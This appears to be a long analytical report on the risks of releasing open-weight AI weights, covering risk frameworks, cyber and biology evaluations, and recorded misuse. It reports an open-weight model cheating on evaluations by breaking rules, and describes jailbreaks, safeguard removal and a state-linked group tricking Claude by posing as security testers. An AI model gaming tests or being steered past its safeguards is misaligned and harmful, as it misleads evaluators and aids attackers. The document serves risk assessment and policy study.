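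Researcher APIs are least convincing as a way of spreading power, because a university that uses one still depends on the company that runs it, and the company can change the terms. Critics such as David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker doubt that public weights remove this dependence either, because a few companies control the computing power.

Limited downloads have another weakness, which Seger and colleagues acknowledge. They expected leaks to be frequent, and LLaMA's weights had escaped within a week.

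Their paper also suggests a useful test for staged access. If a developer has to add many safety measures between stages, it should be more reluctant to publish the weights, because users can then remove those measures. By this standard, Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3's safeguards needed two weeks of strengthening was a warning sign about the release that followed.

### Counting only the added risk

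Kapoor and colleagues replied in 2024 that studies often failed to separate the dangers of open-weight models from dangers that already existed. A language model may give accurate information about a virus, for example, but so does Wikipedia. What matters for a release decision, they argued, is marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the risk from closed models and existing technologies. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

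1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how serious it is without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of what open-weight models add.
5. Consider how difficult it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Withholding a model can prevent only the harm that its release would add, so a study that measures total harm cannot show that withholding is worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against their own steps for assessing risk and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but meant that the evidence was too thin to show an increased risk. That does not show that the risk is low.

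Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, and judged the marginal risk considerable in one of them, fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed long before open-weight models, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people could fine-tune open-weight image generators to depict a particular person, and then anyone could use the altered model without special skill. The models ran on ordinary laptops, so stopping their spread was not feasible.

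The other case was automated searching for software flaws, where they judged it low. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use AI too. Keeping models closed would not obviously help, since a company hosting one would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security team's. They stated that this judgement assumed defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. By August 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, neither assumption was safe, so the judgement needed to be checked again.

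Kapoor and colleagues also accept that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it covers only threats that people have already thought of.

### How small additions accumulate

A release can also look harmless because of what the developer compares it with. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each release seems acceptable. The first edition (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

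In an example with invented numbers, the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100 units. Ten developers publish open-weight models one after another, and each model raises the existing risk by 5%. A safety rule blocks any release that adds more than 10%. After *n* releases, the risk is 100 × 1.05ⁿ.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
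|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 105 | 110.25 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5th | 121.6 | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 155.1 | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |

Each release passes easily, but the ten together raise the risk by about 63%. If the rule instead compared each release with the starting level, it would block the second one.

Defenders can offset the risk that each release adds. If each release raises the risk by 5% and defenders then cut it by 5%, each round multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and after ten rounds it is about 2.5% lower than at the start. If they cut it by only 2% each time, it ends up about a third higher. Small differences in how quickly defences improve can therefore affect the risk as much as the releases do.

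Measuring risk from a fixed starting point also has a problem, because it counts against the tenth developer the risk from nine models that other people released, even though blocking the tenth model would not remove any of them. Comparing a model with what is already available shows what one decision would change, while a fixed starting point is useful for judging whether the overall risk has become too high.

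Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat a model's added risk as minimal if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. But they tell developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different threshold. Under the framework, a model crosses the threshold when the danger it creates outpaces what society can absorb.

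That principle is sensible, but the framework leaves its application to "holistic judgment", which leaves a lot of room for a company that wants to publish. It also recommends lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones. As closed models improve, an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities could therefore face less scrutiny than it would have a year earlier. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai developed that model and so was not a neutral judge of its release.

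### When an equivalent model exists

The tenth developer in the example can reasonably reply that if attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another takes nothing from them and deprives honest users of whatever the new model does better. Attackers could already download an equally capable model by the time OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2. The same was partly true of gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

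The reply is weaker when the equivalent is a closed model, because its owner can refuse requests and close accounts. Two open-weight models with the same test scores may not be equivalent if one needs a data centre and the other runs on a laptop.

The argument is weaker still when an equivalent model is expected but not yet available. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview even though it thought other developers would soon match it. Nearly five months passed between the model's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Even a temporary delay like that helps if defenders use it to make repairs.

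Another problem arises when every developer argues that holding back is pointless because someone else will publish. If two companies have equally dangerous unpublished models, each may publish its weights because it expects the other to. Each can then say that it was right, although neither set of weights would be public if both had refused. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to ignore this argument and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

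Asking whether a model is safe to open is useful if developers can coordinate, or if governments can make them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no common standard for such decisions and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Under these conditions, a company that refuses alone may give up all the benefits of release and only delay the open release of a similar model.

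But Shevlane and Dafoe go too far when they apply the same reasoning to material that is already public, because developers cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, even if they all agree to try. So the defenders' reply is strong when comparable weights can already be downloaded, but fairly weak when it relies on a prediction about rivals.

### What needs measuring

None of these arguments establishes how large the added risk is. To find out, researchers can compare people who use a model with similar people who have only the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. Bengio and colleagues call this an uplift study. For an open-weight model, the people using the model should also have a version without its safeguards, since a serious attacker would make or download one.

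Researchers would need to measure the speed of defence separately. For software flaws, they would need to know how long passes before users install a patch, and how much sooner attackers can now exploit the same flaw. For voice-imitation scams, they would need to know whether people have changed how they check who is calling.

The hardest question to answer is whether rivals would release anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The time between the release of a closed model and the first comparable open-weight one gives a rough idea of how long withholding weights can delay open access, but it doesn't show whether the decision to withhold them influenced competitors. They may have held back for the same reasons, or released their models sooner because they saw an opportunity.

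## Controlled tests of misuse with open-weight models

Researchers usually test a model's dangerous abilities without any attacker present. They give the model a task in a closed environment, score its work, and compare the score with those of other models or human experts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes two other methods. In one, experts probe a model for harmful behaviour. In the other, called an uplift study, volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. Uplift studies come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from testing models alone.

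### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI removed the safeguards from the larger model and fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible at hacking and biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran the test and compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from other developers.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score.

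The release therefore put roughly o3's knowledge of the subject beyond OpenAI's control, although attackers could probably already get most of it from R1 and K2. Wallace and colleagues still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability. Their results suggest that the added risk was small, but don't show that it was zero.

The "worst case" was also limited to what one company's staff could produce in the time they had. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic had the same problem that month when, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still restrict Opus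 4.6 later, but OpenAI could not take back gpt-oss after releasing its weights.

### Counting the months between open and closed

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. Researchers tested an open-weight model, looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well, and counted the months between the two release dates.

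They used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other kind was a longer attack on a simulated network. In the main example, called "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a company network of about 20 computers and must complete a chain of 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

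| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

UK AISI's headline gap of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested. V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack. The institute treats that test as weaker evidence because it uses few simulated networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

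Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The change suggests that open-weight models are catching up, but the evidence for a trend is weak because the ranges overlap, the earlier figures come from internal tests, and a few weeks' difference in one company's release date can change the result. UK AISI also warns that the finding does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that marked unusually large advances in April 2026.

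Other estimates are compatible with this one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, and to GPT-5.2, which was two months older, in general ability. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the ability. News coverage could make the gap sound smaller, as when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working through tasks on its own.

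Attackers may also care about price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. These rates are only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, since someone who runs a downloaded model pays for hardware and electricity instead.

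UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. But its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### Kimi K3 and the use of an unreliable model

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights of Kimi K3, its newest model. They tested the model on The Last Ones and a public test called ExploitBench. ExploitBench starts with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs, and scores how far a model gets towards turning each one into a working attack. In the worst outcome, the attacker can run any program on the target.

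| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into the worst kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the better of the two open-weight models but well behind the closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of hacking. This is speculative, but if it's right, a closed model's safeguards can also delay hacking ability in open-weight models trained on its answers.

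K3 completed all of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. Those odds may be good enough for an attacker with many possible targets.

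The test leaves out defenders who, in a real network, might notice a failed attempt and block the next one. Its designers also made sure that a route through the network existed. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already got into. The finding is useful because it shows that the model can carry out every step of such an attack without human help. It doesn't measure the success rate against a company with a security team, or how many criminals would try.

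When comparing Kimi K3 with closed models, the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards, so an ordinary criminal might get more help from it than from a closed model that scores twice as high.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The gap in months between models can therefore understate what an open-weight release offers an attacker who can't get vetted access to anything better.

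### GLM-5.3

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September 2026, nearly three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Anthropic published its own, by Fasano and colleagues, on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They themselves found that it could build complete working attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could.

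Anthropic staff also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The staff concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and evidence that open-weight models are dangerous makes its own restrictions look justified. The Next Web notes that the company used to complain mainly about intellectual property theft but now objects to open weights mainly on safety grounds. CAISI sells no models, but it is a US government body assessing a Chinese product. Anthropic and CAISI agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model. Anthropic also claims that the model's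 safeguards are weak, which is consistent with what other testers found with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The contrast with Claude doesn't extend to closed models in general. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request. Google and xAI can repair the safeguards for future requests once they learn of a jailbreak.

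The percentage for GLM-5.3 applies only to requests sent to the model as published. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, so even a score of 10% would have offered little more protection against a determined attacker. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, made this point about GLM-5.2, which had resisted jailbreaks and hijacking attempts somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models.

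Testers with no competing model agree that GLM-5.3 is capable of cyberattacks. Irregular, an AI security firm, gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. This count is generous because a single success is enough, as with Kimi K3's one success in ten. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

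Irregular also caught the model ignoring instructions, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes as cheating. A model that finds the answer by breaking the rules can score well on a test of a skill it lacks. But the violations occurred in separate evaluations, so they don't cast much doubt on the three completed attacks. According to its model card, Z.ai restricted which websites GLM-5.3 could reach in its own ExploitBench tests so that the model could not cheat.

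In Z.ai's scores, the apparent gap between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, Baptista and Chen report 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can use them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of attack development, Mythos 5 completed 76 more tasks than GLM-5.3 in two hours (181 to 105) and 117 more in six hours (247 to 130).

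If both models score near the top of a test, the test may be too easy to separate them. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview in the spring, when no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure the model's ability. The company was most worried that the model could combine several flaws into one complete attack, which a comparison limited to finding flaws would have missed.

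The ExploitBench results also show how quickly a gap can shrink. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, about 52 points below the leading closed models' average of 76.2%. Two months later, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 30 points higher, which would close more than half the gap. The comparison is rough because Z.ai ran the later test itself and combined the model's results across three revisions of each task. Still, Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 had scored only eight points higher than GLM-5.2. An average lag of several months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an open-weight developer can catch up when it concentrates on one skill.

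### Which repairs fit into the head start

UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. How much they can do with it depends on how long repairs take. Suppose a company gives a closed model to defenders immediately, and anyone can download an equally capable model *T* days later. Defenders deal with a software flaw in time if

*d + r + u ≤ T*

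where *d* is the number of days until they find the flaw, *r* is the time programmers need to write and test a repair, and *u* is the time until users install it. Four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days. The durations below are invented, but they show which part of the process causes the delay.

| What needs repair | *d* | *r* | *u* | Total days | Done in 120 days? | Done in 210 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
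| A browser that updates itself | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| A component that other companies build into their products | 30 | 30 | 120 | 180 | No | Yes |
| Hospital equipment that technicians service once a year | 30 | 60 | Up to 365 | Up to 455 | Only if service is due soon | Only if service is due soon |
| A program nobody maintains | 30 | No repair | – | – | No | No |

A longer head start helps most with the second kind, because the browser is safe either way and someone has to replace or disconnect the abandoned program. Papadatos made a similar point to TechCrunch, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

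The table treats each flaw as if programmers had nothing else to do. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. To repair 10,000 of them, programmers would have to finish about 83 a day to be done within 120 days, or about 48 a day within 210 days. Once programmers are fully occupied, finding flaws faster helps only by letting them start with the worst ones.

Patches can also help attackers for a while, because an attacker who compares the old and new versions of a program may be able to work out the flaw and use it against people who have not updated. ExploitBench measures how well models turn a known flaw into an attack, and GLM-5.3 is much better at this than earlier open-weight models. A patch that is released during the head start but reaches users after it ends could therefore leave them worse off for a time than if nobody had found the flaw.

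In the actual case, 143 days passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights. Under the invented figures, that would be enough time for the browser but not for the shared component. The real head start was longer in one respect, because GLM-5.3 was still worse than the best closed models at building attacks. It was shorter for organisations outside Glasswing, which could install other people's repairs but could not use Mythos Preview to check their own systems.

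Defenders also face repeated deadlines. Each stronger closed model can find flaws that the last one missed, and a new open-weight model follows some months later. If repairing one batch of flaws takes longer than the interval between closed models, the backlog grows even though defenders always get access first.

A writer for Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone to be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, by improving security rather than relying on guardrails and export bans. The calculation supports the advice about security, because installing fixes quickly protects people whichever model an attacker uses. It gives less support to abandoning restrictions, because a delay of even a few months matters for any system whose owner could finish a repair in that time.

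The formula is of little use against a biological weapon, because biological defences are generally slower to develop and distribute than a software update, and there may be no equivalent of a patch. This is one reason much of the research on making open-weight models safer has focused on biology.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Only safeguards trained into the weights come with every downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make this hard enough that fewer people manage it.

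One approach is to alter a finished model so that it loses dangerous knowledge ("unlearning") or resists further training. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. The other approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. A model trained to refuse may still contain the answer, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data, some skill and computing power.

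Several teams have had some success with filtering training data, which significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology and made it harder to teach them harmful behaviour from a small number of examples. For one team, led by Kyle O'Brien, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien also co-wrote the survey, though it covers the failures too.

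One of those failures involved gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found that a version of data filtering made no useful difference. Casper and colleagues cannot say exactly why filtering worked elsewhere, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering took. Outsiders need those details as well as the weights to learn which filters work.

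Filtering training data seems to last longest when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for habits such as toxic language or obedience to harmful requests. Narrow topics are probably harder to filter because the model can reconstruct them from related material. Researchers have found that language models can piece together facts that no single training document states. Developers can prevent this by removing more of the field, but that makes the model less useful to honest biologists.

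Hacking is an even harder case because defenders need to know how attacks work to find and repair flaws. It is an open question whether filtering can remove the ability to attack and leave the ability to defend. If it can't, GLM-5.3's developer could have made it safe this way only by making it much less useful for security work.

Filtering is also difficult at scale. Training data contains many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. A developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Filtering does not stop a user from giving the finished model a document that contains the missing facts, though the user would have to find it first.

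In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model, but they are comparing it with safeguards that are easy to remove. They also recommend preparing society for misuse, because nobody can rely on prevention once weights are public.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured people's performance, whereas all of the tests above measure models. In a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

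Novices with a mid-2025 model did not do much better than novices without one. They should have if the near-expert scores in OpenAI's written test translated directly into practice. Perhaps those with the model did not know what to ask, could not tell good advice from bad, or lacked manual skills that no text can supply. Scores on written tests may therefore exaggerate the danger from beginners, but they may be a better guide to the danger from trained biologists, who can use a correct answer.

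The models may have had an effect even if the result was not statistically significant. Suppose two equal groups, with as many people in total as this trial, attempt a task that about half of people can complete. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 16 percentage points, so researchers could miss a real improvement of 10 points. To detect an effect half as large, they would need about four times as many people.

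The trial also does not isolate the effect of openness, because Hong and colleagues compared having AI help with not having it. Even a large benefit would not have shown whether publishing weights adds to the danger, since people might have got the same help from a closed model. To find out, researchers would need at least three groups, all with ordinary internet access:

- one with no AI model
- one with the best closed model, with its usual safeguards on
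- one with the best open-weight model, with its safeguards removed

The difference between the second and third groups would estimate what the open-weight model adds for someone who can already use a closed one. It could be negative if the closed model is much more capable and rarely refuses. The difference would probably be small for ordinary laboratory tasks, which a closed model is unlikely to refuse. It might be larger for tasks closer to making a weapon, but researchers cannot safely ask volunteers to attempt those.

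The trial's date also matters. If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, they had probably reached the general ability of mid-2025 closed models by mid-2026. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore somewhat reassuring about what novices could do with the open-weight models of that time, but it is weak evidence about the stronger models developers have released since.

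## Recorded misuse of released models

Most of the recorded misuse of open-weight models involves sexual images of real people. By November 2022, three months after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights, people were using Civitai, a new website for image models, to share versions they had fine-tuned to depict particular people.

### Deepfake models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected details of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Most were small add-on files that contain only the changes to a model, which makes them quick to produce and easy to share. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

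The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They manually reviewed the names and descriptions and judged that about 2,080 variants were meant to depict an identifiable person. Of these, 96% were of women.

It is less clear how many of the downloads led to sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and almost none "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models. Someone who downloaded a model might have made thousands of images with it or none, and the count leaves out everything that people shared privately.

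Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Making those add-ons required Flux's weights, although some of their makers would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion. Total "Celebrity" uploads rose, so Flux probably added to the problem, but Civitai's growth may explain part of the increase.

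Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has legal permission to view child sexual abuse material in order to have it removed. Its analysts check each image against UK law, which treats an AI-generated image like a photograph if people cannot tell the two apart. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* counts 4,586 AI-generated abuse images in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on that year. AI-generated videos increased much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the charity's *Harm without limits* (2026).

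Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports the charity's latest figures, which cover only still images. Analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The charity's website lists a slightly higher total for 2025, but by either total the monthly average has nearly tripled.

These are counts of images that analysts found and assessed. They depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, and one person can generate a large set of images of the same child, so they don't measure the number of offenders or victims. They also exclude images that people keep offline or send through encrypted services, which the Internet Watch Foundation thinks are a substantial proportion of the total.

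The totals also don't show which model made each image. The evidence about that comes from offenders' forums, where analysts found that open-weight image models were the "tool of choice". Some forums ban members who use hosted models, because a company's records could identify them. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 fine-tuned models, some trained on pictures of known victims. This is good evidence about what those communities prefer, since members have little reason to mislead one another about it, but it is weaker evidence about people who don't use such forums and may just pick the easiest app.

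Children's own reports are harder to connect with any kind of model. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The children may not know how an image was made, and the figures can include images made with ordinary photo editing.

A closed model can do this kind of harm very quickly if its host allows it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its figures are not comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's. xAI restricted the feature after an international outcry. Stability AI could not have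 done the same for copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

### Altered language models

Researchers have also tried to count language models without safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with known "uncensored" models and used records of which model came from which to find others. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for telltale words and used an AI model to sort the results. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) also surveys altered models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a count for one popular method of stopping models from refusing requests.

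| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including those that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Repositories of models with altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original models whose safeguards somebody had removed | 3,471, plus 8,164 compressed copies |
| Michigan Public | Models altered by one method | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

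The definitions differ too much for the table to show a trend. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is the most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, with more than 19 million downloads. Its developer released it without safeguards for other developers to build on, so most of those downloads were probably for ordinary work.

10a Labs found that people published about 89 altered models a month until late 2025, when a free tool automated the process, and about 338 a month afterwards. Other users then compressed the models to run on home computers and posted the copies under their own accounts. One account that had posted 936 of these copies is no longer on Hugging Face, but people had already copied its files elsewhere.

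Having an altered model is not misuse, since someone might want one for writing horror fiction or studying malware. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that used such models and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document processing made up 16% each. An AI classifier labelled 25% of the programs explicitly malicious, a category that included fraud and malware but also content that merely exploited the missing safeguards. Nobody measured the classifier's accuracy. The programs averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark, so most were probably little used.

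Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on models without safeguards, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. The forum users were mainly interested in erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Some experienced members taught newcomers to build their own alternatives to the malicious chatbots that others sell.

Many of these models are small. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs collected had between 3 and 8 billion weights, whereas GLM-5.3, which did well in hacking tests, has 753 billion. Larger models may soon become more common among them. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Californian start-up that began selling a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards about a month after Z.ai released the weights.

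### Self-hosted models, criminals and states

Some people who run a model on their own computer leave it reachable from the internet, often by mistake. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such computers in 130 countries over roughly ten months of scanning. All ran Ollama, a popular program for downloading and using open-weight models. Nearly half let the model use other software as well as write text.

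A scan like this shows where models are running but reveals almost nothing about what people ask them. A stranger could use an exposed machine to write spam, and its owner would get the blame. The scan also misses models on computers closed to outsiders, the kind a careful criminal would use.

Investigators have tied a few cases to particular models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. But the malware used a copy of Qwen hosted through Hugging Face, so the attackers gave up much of the privacy that open weights offer. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained its name.

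In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta's licence prohibited such use, and Özcan and colleagues cite the case to show how little a licence can do. The project came to light because the researchers published a paper about it, and a state that wanted to keep such work secret could choose not to publish.

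Criminals have used both open-weight and closed models. WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, went on sale in 2023 and reportedly used EleutherAI's open-weight GPT-J. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products with the same name. It found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other ran on xAI's closed model Grok, with instructions designed to get around Grok's safeguards.

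### What a host can see

Companies with closed models publish many more cases of misuse. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation and simple coding. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand money for keeping it private.

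Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had split the job into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude they were testing a client's security. Hosting the model let Anthropic notice the activity, ban the accounts and warn the victims, but did not prevent the attack.

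Nobody is in a position to write such a report about most downloaded models, which, as WYSU (2026) points out, don't even need an internet connection. The number of cases the public hears about depends on three things:

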